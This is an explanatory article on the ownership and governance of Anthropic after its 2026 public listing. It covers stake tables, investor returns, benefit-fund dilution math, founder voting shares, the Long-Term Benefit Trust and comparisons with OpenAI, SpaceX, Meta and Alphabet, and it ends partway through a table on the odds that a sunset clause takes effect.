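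The public's 6% and Amazon's 14.6% are both correct, but they can't be compared directly because they are fractions of different totals. Amazon also holds notes that it has not yet converted into shares. If it converted them all, it would have 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the shares outstanding after the conversion. Its stake would be about 19% of the fully diluted total, which also includes the shares that would come from everyone else's options and notes.

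| Holder | Shares | Part of the fully diluted total | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, including unconverted notes | 3.48 billion | 19% | $289 billion |
| Seven founders (estimate) | 2.3 billion | 13% | $195 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 10% | $147 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | 6% | $94 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 5% | $70 billion |
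| Other six buyers in the private sale (that purchase only) | 0.19 billion | 1% | $16 billion |
| Staff, earlier investors and everyone else | 8.3 billion | 46% | $690 billion |

The founders' row is the least certain of those with a named holder. Before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly owned about 2% of the company. He has said that the seven founders have roughly equal stakes, so together they would have had about 14%, which the new shares diluted to about 13%. The last row is a remainder that includes the staff's shares and options and venture funds' holdings, and the totals above do not show how much belongs to each.

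None of these owners should expect dividends soon. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes the filing, has a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends". For now, the owners' return has to come from a rise in the share price.

Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed, so their stakes in Anthropic ultimately belong to their shareholders. An indirect stake is calculated by multiplying the percentages along the chain. Amazon owns 19% of Anthropic, so someone who owns 1% of Amazon indirectly owns about 0.2% of Anthropic. Jeff Bezos owns somewhat less than a tenth of Amazon, which gives him between 1% and 2% of Anthropic, nearly as much as Anthropic's chief executive has. Ordinary savers with Amazon or Alphabet shares have also had a small indirect stake in Anthropic for years.

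A supplier that owns shares also has mixed interests. Suppose Google charges Anthropic $10 more for computing. Anthropic's profit falls by $10, and Google bears $1.34 of that loss through its 13.4% stake, but it is still $8.66 better off. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees when customers buy Claude through their cloud marketplaces. According to Lichtenberg, these sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

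### How much growth came before the public could buy

Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. The Next Web reports $380 billion for February 2026, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. Anthropic listed in November at about $1.5 trillion, nearly four times its February valuation.

An investor who bought in February did not make four times their money, though, because part of the increase was cash from newly sold shares. To find the return between two funding rounds, divide the later valuation *before* the new money by the earlier valuation *after* its new money:

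*return per share = (later valuation − new money) ÷ earlier valuation*.

In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the company was worth $900 billion without the new cash. Investors who bought shares in the earlier round, at a valuation of $380 billion, therefore had a return of at most 2.37 times. The exact figure is lower because Anthropic also gave shares to staff between the rounds. Ignoring dilution altogether would give a return of 2.54 times.

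Share prices measure investors' returns more directly for the period between May and the listing. According to Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, investors in the May round paid $589.01 a share. By the time Anthropic listed at $83 a share, the number of shares had grown about tenfold, which suggests that it had split each share into ten. On that assumption, the May price was equivalent to $58.90, and the May investors had made 41% by November, compared with a 55% rise in the valuation.

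| | Valuation | $100 invested in February, by valuation | $100 invested in February, after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $100 | $100 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $254 | $237 |
| Listing, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $395 | $334 |

People who bought in the offering at $83 received none of this gain. To do as well as the February investors, they would need the share price to reach about $277, which would value Anthropic at $5 trillion. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

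The earliest large investors did far better. Amazon's notes from 2023 and 2024 convert to shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News, so at the listing price they had gained about 40-fold or 16-fold. Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion, which excludes some of Amazon's notes.

Anthropic raised $141 billion before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and kept about $117 billion from it. The total is about $258 billion, compared with a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The difference of more than $1.2 trillion went, on paper, to people and companies that already had a claim on the shares.

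Early investors took more risk. In 2023 Anthropic had little revenue, and many start-ups that looked just as promising have failed. A fair measure of what private investors earn from AI would include those failures. But American law generally limits private share sales to institutions, wealthy individuals and insiders, so most households could not have bought in February.

### Who owns listed shares

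The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts divide American households by wealth and estimate what each group holds. In 2025 the richest 1% owned about half of the corporate stock and mutual fund shares held by households. The next 9% owned about 37%, the next 40% about 12%, and the poorer half about 1%.

If 130 million American households owned all of Anthropic in these proportions, and the company were worth $1.5 trillion, households in the top 1% would have an average of about $580,000 each in Anthropic stock. Households in the bottom half would have an average of about $230 each. If the share price then doubled, a typical household in the bottom half would gain about $230, which would help but would not replace a lost wage for long.

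The Federal Reserve's figures slightly exaggerate the concentration of stock ownership because they count workplace pensions separately. Its *Survey of Consumer Finances*, which includes stock in retirement accounts, found that 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, though only 21% owned shares directly. People usually cite the 58% figure to show that "most Americans own stock". It is accurate, but it counts a family with $500 in a retirement account the same as one with $50 million.

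Many savers will end up owning Anthropic stock without choosing it, because index funds buy every company on a published list. Most large indexes weight a company by the value of the shares that can trade freely, not all its shares. If an index covers companies worth $75 trillion in total and counts only the $93.5 billion of Anthropic stock sold in the offering, Anthropic would make up 0.12% of the index. A worker with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the index would own about $62 of Anthropic stock. When early holders become free to sell, Anthropic's weight rises and the fund has to buy more shares at the market price.

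Some pension schemes promise members a fixed pension, which stays the same whether the scheme's shares do well or badly. If AI stocks soar, the employer can contribute less, and if the employer is a city or state, taxpayers may benefit. In schemes where each worker has an individual account, the worker gets the gains and bears the losses.

Household figures for one country also leave out foreign owners. In *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020), Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, estimated that foreign investors owned about 40% of American corporate stock in 2019. There is no equally good estimate of worldwide stock ownership by wealth group. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of all wealth, and the poorest half own 2%. Stock is probably more concentrated than wealth as a whole, since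 people with little wealth tend to have it in a home, land or cash.

A public listing therefore increases the number of people who can own part of a lab much more than the number who do. Some labs have promised to pass on part of their gains to people who own no shares. The value of such a promise depends on whether it is legally binding, who can change it, and who picks the recipients.

### OpenAI's profit cap

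In 2019 OpenAI, until then a pure nonprofit, created a company that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected lower caps for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

A cap of 100 times is very high. Amazon's 2023 notes, among the most profitable investments anyone has made in AI, would not have reached that cap at 40 times their cost. The lower caps on later investors were more likely to matter, because those investors put in far more money.

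The cap was binding because it was a term of OpenAI's agreements with its investors, but the parties could agree to change it. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had decided to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times within ten years.

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished its caps on investors' returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not announce how many shares the warrant covers.

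Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors put in $100, their returns are capped at an average of ten times their investment, and the company pays out *V* in total. Under the caps, the nonprofit receives whatever exceeds $1,000. With a 26% stake, it receives 26% of every dollar paid out, or 0.26*V*.

| Total paid out (*V*) | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
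|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | $130 |
| $1,351 | $351 | $351 |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | $780 |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | $2,600 |

The nonprofit does better with the stake below $1,351 and with the caps above it. This crossing point is only an illustration because the real caps varied between investors, and the warrant would narrow the gap at high values by an unknown amount. But the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. OpenAI designed the caps for the case in which AI earned extremely large sums, and in that case less money now goes to the public purpose than OpenAI first promised.

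The Foundation owns its shares outright, so its stake is harder to take away than the profit caps were to loosen. New share sales can still dilute it. If OpenAI sells new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake falls from 26% to 23.4%. OpenAI has raised more money since October 2025, so the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen unless it received additional shares. When OpenAI makes its prospectus public, it should show the current percentage.

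The Foundation's directors choose who benefits. They first committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI's risks. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation as a charity, and they negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. People who hope to benefit have no say in how the Foundation spends its money.

### The Windfall Clause

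*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a different kind of promise, in which an AI company would sign a contract, well before it had large profits, to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The payment would rise in brackets, like income tax. The paper measures profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that the brackets would grow with the economy.

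In their illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product. It would pay 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. With a gross world product of $120 trillion, the 1%, 20% and 50% rates would start at profits of $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion.

| Annual profit | Payment | Part of profit |
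|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | 8.5% |
| $15 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 24% |

For the $2 trillion company, the calculation is 1% of $1,080 billion plus 20% of $800 billion. A common mistake is to apply the top rate to the whole profit, which would give $400 billion.

The case for signing early is that nobody yet knows which company will win. A lab with a one in a hundred chance of earning trillions gives up little by promising a part of them, and it may gain goodwill from staff, customers and governments. The same promise would cost far more once the company had the trillions. O'Keefe and colleagues also argued that American company law would let directors sign, because courts give them wide freedom to make corporate gifts that plausibly help the business.

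The clause would do nothing if AI profits were large but not astronomical. In Goldstein and Salib's competitive scenario for 2045, each lab's profit is only 0.015% of gross world product, far below the first bracket. The clause is meant for a case where one company earns a significant part of the world's income, and it would not help if income shifted from labour to capital without any single firm standing out.

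Profit is also easier to hide than shares. A lab that spends all its revenue on computing reports no profit and owes nothing, while its owners grow rich through the share price. It could also move profits into a company that had not signed the clause. A court would have to enforce the contract against a company that might by then be the most powerful in the world. Supporters can reply that many contracts bind firms more powerful than the other party, and that a broken public promise would at least give governments a reason to act. Still, no leading lab had publicly adopted the clause by the time OpenAI gave up its caps.

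### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

A month before its listing, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) a fund with 5% of its stock, and said that its board could add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The company's main example is workers who suffer from AI's effects on the labour market.

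Anthropic has already contributed the initial 5% of its shares to the public-interest fund. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the final prospectus, puts the contribution at 846,840,960 Class N shares, worth about $70.3 billion at the listing price. Anthropic calculated the 5% from its fully diluted shares on 30 June. It then sold new shares in November, which left the fund with about 4.7%.

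Each additional 2% step is optional and requires a decision by the board. The share's closing price must also have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average of the last ten days must be above it too.

Anthropic's announcement left the size of the steps unclear. "Every 50% increase" above a baseline could mean 50% of the original value each time, so that the milestones would be $124.50, $166, $207.50 and so on. A tenfold rise would then pass 18 of them. According to the final prospectus, however, each milestone is 50% above the *previous milestone*. The steps compound, and the number that the price has passed after growing by a factor *g* is the whole-number part of

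ln(*g*) / ln(1.5).

For a tenfold rise this is 5.68, so the price has passed five milestones. It reaches $830, short of the sixth milestone at $945.

Five additions of 2% to the original 5% seem to make 15%. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) adds the first three steps in this way and reaches 11%. But Anthropic would create new shares for each contribution, and this increases the total. If the fund has a fraction *p* before a step, it has

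(*p* + 0.02) / 1.02

after it. The table starts from 4.7% and assumes that the board makes every permitted contribution, the fund gives nothing away, and Anthropic issues no other shares.

| Milestone | Share price | Fund's maximum part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | $83 | 4.7% |
| First | $124.50 | 6.6% |
| Second | $186.75 | 8.4% |
| Third | $280.13 | 10.2% |
| Fourth | $420.19 | 11.9% |
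| Fifth | $630.28 | 13.7% |

After a tenfold rise, the fund could have at most about 14% of Anthropic, worth around $2.3 trillion. If the board added nothing, the original shares would be worth about $0.7 trillion, so the board's discretion would be worth up to $1.6 trillion. That value would come from the other shareholders, who would each lose about 9% of their stake through dilution.

Anthropic has put the promised shares into a limited liability company that it wholly owns. It says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity to keep its choice of giving methods open. The shares have therefore not yet left Anthropic. Accountants do not treat them as outstanding, as Token Runner notes, because a company that owns its own stock through a subsidiary owes that part of its profits to itself. The public gains only when the fund gives away shares or the money from selling them. American private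 foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, but that rule does not apply to this fund, and Anthropic has not announced a minimum payout or a deadline.

Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes until it approves separate rules for governing the fund. Stewards will then make those decisions. The first four are three of the company's founders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, who is its president, and Jack Clark) and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, in the United States or abroad. It has promised more detail on governance in the coming months, and the rules could still add independent stewards or fixed payouts.

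The announcement made the initial 5% "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, Anthropic reported in its registration statement that it had contributed the shares. Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the filing.

### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good. The new fund makes up a quarter of this. The rest comes from two older schemes: the founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity, and a programme in which the company matches the shares employees pledge.

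The company has not published how the other 15% divides, but it can be roughly estimated. If the founders had about 14% before the listing, their pledge of 80% of that is about 11%. The employees' pledges and the company's matching shares would be the remaining 4% or so. At the listing price, the founders' pledge would be worth around $156 billion, more than twice as much as the fund.

The money the founders have pledged is also the least secure part. According to the final prospectus, the pledges express an intention, and each founder can withdraw at any time. No charity could sue for the money. 日本時事新聞 reports that the timing, amount and recipients of each gift will depend on the founder's circumstances, on taxes and on the market. A founder could wait decades, or choose a cause that few people would call a public benefit. Whether the gifts are made depends on the characters of the seven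 founders and on how embarrassed they would be to break a public promise. They made the pledge when the company was founded and have repeated it now that the shares are worth a great deal, which is some evidence that they will keep it.

The employees' programme is further along. About half of the staff take part, and Anthropic has been issuing shares to match their pledges, including about 28 million after 30 September 2026. Anthropic does not control shares that have reached a charity.

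If the founders and the fund keep all their commitments, a much larger part of Anthropic's gains will go to good causes than is usual for a company of its size. A small group of insiders will choose the recipients, and a person who loses work to AI will have no right to any of the money. A tax, or a law requiring labs to transfer shares to a state fund, could create such a right without the company's consent.

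## Finding who controls a listed lab

Those who receive a lab's profits may not control it. Amazon has one of the largest claims on Anthropic's profits but cannot vote on ordinary matters, and the share that carries a majority of Anthropic's votes has no claim on profits. To find out who controls a lab, a reader needs its charter (the document that sets out each share class's rights), its rules for electing directors, and its contracts with the companies it depends on.

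### Four steps

1. List the votes of each share class. Count votes rather than shares, and check whether the number of votes per share is fixed or can change.
2. Find who elects each director. A charter can reserve seats for one class of shares or for an outside body, so the winner of the general shareholder vote may not choose most of the board.
3. Find who can change the charter. A right is weak if somebody else can delete it. In Delaware, an amendment normally needs the board's approval and then a majority of the shareholder votes. A class whose own rights would get worse can usually vote on it separately.
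4. Look for control by contract. Lenders and suppliers may be able to withhold money or equipment, and some shareholders sign a proxy, which lets another person vote their shares. American companies attach their main contracts to the registration statement as exhibits.

The most common mistake is to stop after the first step. That would wrongly suggest that the founders choose Anthropic's whole board, and that nobody controls OpenAI, because its nonprofit has only about a quarter of the shares.

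### The general vote at Anthropic

Just before its listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that its seven founders own. The founders are the Amodeis, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to Anthropic's registration statement, this share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Class A shares together have the other 49.9%, and Class N shares have no vote except where the law requires one.

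The number of votes on the Class F share adjusts automatically. If there are *A* Class A shares, it has

(0.501 / 0.499) × *A*

votes, or slightly more than one for every Class A share. A founder with ten votes a share eventually loses the majority if the company keeps issuing ordinary shares. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that new Class A shares cannot dilute the founders' majority at Anthropic. The model for this was Palantir, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The three founders of Palantir, a data analysis company, have shares whose votes adjust to give them just under half of the total.

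Anthropic's founders also own ordinary Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, or about 1.7 billion in all. This is fewer than the 2.3 billion estimated earlier from Amodei's reported 2% stake, so the founders probably own closer to 9% of the fully diluted total than 13%. About 13.4 billion shares were outstanding after the listing. Amazon and the seven buyers in the private sale, including Google, held at least 3.9 billion of these as Class N, which leaves about 9.5 billion Class A shares.

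| Holder | Part of Class A | Part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' company, through Class F | None | 50.1% |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 18% | 8.8% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 12% | 5.9% |
| Staff, earlier investors and other Class A holders | 71% | 35.2% |
| Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | None | 0% |

An investor who owns 10% of Class A has 10% × 49.9%, or 4.99%, of the general vote. At the listing price, this stake would cost about $79 billion. It could not change the result of any vote as long as the founders agree with one another, because they hold 50.1%. Voting *weight*, the percentage of votes a holder can cast, therefore differs from voting *power*, the ability to change an outcome. The public has 49.9% of the voting weight but normally no voting power. Anthropic told buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any shareholder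 vote or election.

The investor's voting power could also shrink. Class N shares generally become Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold all 1.94 billion of its issued shares on the market, there would be about 11.4 billion Class A shares, and the investor's portion of the general vote would fall from 4.99% to about 4.1%. The founders would still have 50.1% through Class F.

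If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, however, its votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. A majority of Class A then decides the matter, and the investor with 10% of Class A has, in effect, 10% of the whole vote. While all seven founders remain, any four can prevent this by agreeing. If only three remained, two would be enough.

### The trust and the board

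The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its single Class T share, but Zinner notes that one of those seats requires an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders.

The trust can lose its majority if it is slow to fill that fourth seat, and this has already happened. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed the directors in early October, when one of the trust's seats had been empty since May. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. If the board split evenly, the charter then in force let the chief executive break the tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

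The same list shows how the board changed when the company went public. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected one director, and holders of common shares elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei. After the listing, the general vote elected all three directors. Outside investors therefore lost the one seat they had filled separately, and the founders gained the votes to decide who fills it.

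The trust has five positions for trustees, who serve one-year terms and can serve any number of them. The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Four positions were filled at the time of the listing:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the health charity executive, is the chair.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on defence and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
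- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Without equity, they lack the most obvious reason to put profit first. But nobody outside the trust elects them, and Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, as a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes. Shah, who chairs the trust, is also a steward of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund alongside three of the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check.

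The trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing and removing directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive. It does not run the company or set its strategy. Trustees who objected to releasing a model could not stop the release directly. They would have to persuade or replace their directors, which takes time. The charter as amended in September required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would at least give trustees a chance to act.

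### Who can change or end the trust's powers

Under the ordinary Delaware rule, neither the founders nor the trust can rewrite Anthropic's charter alone. An amendment needs approval from both the board, where the trust elects most of the members, and the shareholders, whose vote the founders control.

Before the listing, the trust's own share had further protection because converting it into an ordinary share required the trust's consent and supermajorities (majorities well above one half) of several other share classes. The charter had no procedure for overriding the trust, so loops reasoned that any such procedure had to be in the agreement that created the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, criticized the secrecy of that agreement four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement. Anthropic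 included the agreement among the exhibits.

Anthropic said from the start, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, because the arrangement was an experiment and might need repair. Critics worried that Amazon, Google and other investors might use this provision to remove the trust when it became inconvenient. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) added that the company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough equity for long enough, could also go to court to enforce the trust's terms.

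After the registration statement appeared, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) called these votes tie-breakers. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can check the founders only if they fail to win the employees' support, and the investors whom critics feared are no longer the main threat to it.

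Employees might be good judges of such a dispute, because they know the technology and many joined for the company's mission. However, they work for one side and own stock whose price may depend on the result. They also lose their Class E shares, and therefore their votes, if they leave for a competitor, even if they resign in protest.

### Control by contract

Suppliers can influence a lab without holding any votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement and finds several kinds of such influence.

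Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, a form of debt. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during the agreement's "Breach Period". Unpaid interest becomes part of the debt each quarter, so $10 billion of rent would grow to $15.6 billion after five years at 9%, or $19.0 billion at 13%. The higher rate gives Anthropic a strong reason to avoid a breach, and gives Broadcom some influence over Anthropic's decisions.

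Google could make up to $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contract. Amazon's funding also depended on milestones. AMD agreed to buy Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. A revenue target can affect safety decisions even if Google never asks for anything. If a lab is slightly short of the target, delaying a model costs it the funding as well as the sales.

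Anthropic kept $117 billion from its November share sales, which weakened this kind of influence. By then only $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained, according to Zinner, and a company with so much cash can more easily do without it. Computing capacity is harder to replace. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, can end its computing agreements with Anthropic from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk has no vote at Anthropic, but he could force it to find other computers within three months.

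Zinner cautions that a supplier may hold the rights in these contracts without ever having used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers also have reasons not to use them. Broadcom would lose a very large customer if it pushed too hard, and a supplier that owns Anthropic stock loses money when the company does badly. Contracts can also restrict suppliers. Rijo reports a clause that caps Amazon's stake at 12%. Amazon's issued shares came to 14.6% of those outstanding after the listing, so the clause presumably uses a different total or has exceptions.

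The exhibits also include two irrevocable proxies, which let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The charities keep the profit rights. A founder who gives shares to charity on these terms can still vote them.

### SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI

| Company | Who holds most general votes | Who elects most directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The seven founders' company, with 50.1% | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
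| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about 82.4% | Musk, through Class B shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than 61% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, with just over half | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| OpenAI | Not listed | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them |

SpaceX is the simplest case, since Musk alone wins both kinds of vote. Suppose he has 42% of the equity, the figure in the investor letter from May, all in Class B shares with ten votes each. If nobody else owns Class B shares, the formula from the ten-share company gives him 88% of the votes. The registration statement has 82.4%, which would fit if other people owned Class B shares equal to about 3.5% of the company. On these figures, Musk could sell about 70% of his holding and still win every general vote with 12% of the company, assuming that the shares he sells drop to one vote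 each, as is usual. He could keep the right to choose most of the directors even longer, because that requires most of the Class B shares rather than most of the votes.

The same formula can work backwards. If a controller has a fraction *v* of the votes and owns all the shares with *m* votes, and everyone else has one vote a share, the controller's part of the equity is

*v* / (*v* + *m*(1 − *v*)).

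For a holder with 61% of the votes and ten votes a share, the formula gives an equity stake of 13.5%, close to Zuckerberg's actual stake in Meta. It does not work for Alphabet, because Alphabet's Class C shares are equity but carry no votes.

Alphabet's annual proxy statements, which it sends to shareholders before they vote, show that neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed, other shareholders would decide. Neither is the chief executive, but a controller can replace a company's managers without being one of them.

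OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls the business without owning a majority of its shares. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, the OpenAI Foundation has the exclusive right to appoint the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. When Delaware's attorney general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, she required that the Foundation's safety and security committee be able to halt the release of a model. But nearly everyone on the Foundation's board was then also a director of the business, and people who sit on both boards may find it hard to judge their own decisions. She gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the business's board, including the committee's chair.

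OpenAI's history also shows the limits of this right. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The charter gave the directors the final decision, but they could not carry it out without employees and a supplier of computing power. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they tried to remove a popular chief executive.

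### The votes of index fund managers

A saver who buys an index fund gets the gains from its shares, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes. The three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, therefore have far more votes than their own wealth would give them. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that the three together cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

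If index funds came to hold a quarter of Anthropic's Class A shares, their managers would have about 12.5% of the general vote. Their votes would matter if the founders were deadlocked, but otherwise they could be outvoted every time. At Alphabet, index fund managers' votes would matter whenever Page and Brin disagreed.

Managers still have some influence when they are certain to lose, because a large protest vote embarrasses a board. To measure a protest, remove the controller's votes from the total. If a fraction *s* of all votes supports a proposal and a controller with a fraction *c* opposes it, support among everyone else is

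*s* / (1 − *c*).

Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal can appear to have failed badly, with 30% of all votes, even though 77% of the other votes supported it.

Index managers cannot sell a company's shares while the company stays in the index, so voting is one of their few ways to object, but they have little reason to spend money on it. A manager that charges savers 0.05% a year earns only $500,000 more each year if better supervision adds $1 billion to the value of its funds. Bebchuk and Hirst argued that such managers therefore spend too little on supervision and defer too much to executives. Some managers now let savers choose among several voting policies, though savers then need to know and care about the choice.

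The companies that compile indexes can apply stronger pressure, since they can exclude a company altogether. S&P Dow Jones stopped adding companies with unequal share classes to its main American indexes in 2017, then reversed the decision in 2023. The exclusion had left index investors without some of the largest new technology stocks.

### The case for and against founder control

Anthropic wanted to insulate its founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A safety measure can be expensive for a lab's owners and mainly help people who own no shares. Suppose delaying a risky model would cost a lab $10 billion and spare the public $50 billion of harm. Shareholders with equal votes who cared only about their investment would reject the delay. Founders who held a tenth of the profit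 rights but controlled the vote could choose the delay, bearing $1 billion of the cost themselves and imposing the other $9 billion on the remaining owners.

The arithmetic is the same when the founders act selfishly. If a decision costs the company $10 billion but brings the founders $1.5 billion in private benefits, such as a deal with another business they own, they gain $0.5 billion after bearing their $1 billion share of the loss. When founders have small profit rights, other shareholders bear most of the cost of their generosity or selfishness, so unequal votes protect a mission only as well as the founders do. Anthropic's structure allows a large gap between profit rights and votes. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote.

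Supporters can answer that giving the shares away also makes a founder less tempted to rush out a dangerous product, because a founder with almost no profit rights would gain little money from it. But founders may also want to win a race, keep their jobs or shape the future according to their own ideas.

Founder control also doesn't remove competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. If so, the founders are under pressure to move quickly even if no shareholder can force them to, and their suppliers' milestones add to that pressure.

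Anthropic's arrangement has an advantage over SpaceX's, because seven people share the general vote and a separate trust elects most of the board. A reckless founder would have to win over three others and then deal with directors the trust had chosen. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that the Class F share and the trust both concentrate control at the top. At most twelve people, seven founders and five trustees, choose the whole board. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety, and none of its four members became known through work in AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

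### Clauses that end unequal votes

Sunset clauses are a compromise between permanent founder control and equal votes from the start. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that the benefits of founder control tend to fade, because the best leader for a new company may not be the best one twenty years later. The risks tend to rise as founders sell shares and bear less of the damage from bad decisions. They proposed that unequal votes should end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders chose to extend them.

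Share prices mostly support the first part of this argument. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes start out valued more highly than similar companies with one share class, but lose this advantage within roughly a decade. This may explain why the technology companies in Jay Ritter's data did so well in their first three years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the SEC, compared 157 companies that had listed with unequal votes. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent unequal votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses. However, companies that accept a sunset clause may differ in other ways, and few companies in his sample had been listed that long.

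Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon objected in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed date is arbitrary. A controller about to lose power might sell the company or take a large risk. They preferred clauses that take effect after an event, such as the founder leaving or selling most of their shares.

Anthropic's Class F share has a clause of the second kind, under which it ends once the number of founders still at the company, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. If each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least three remain after *t* years comes from the binomial distribution with *p* = 0.95^*t*.

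| Years after the listing | Chance that the founders still control the general vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | 97% |
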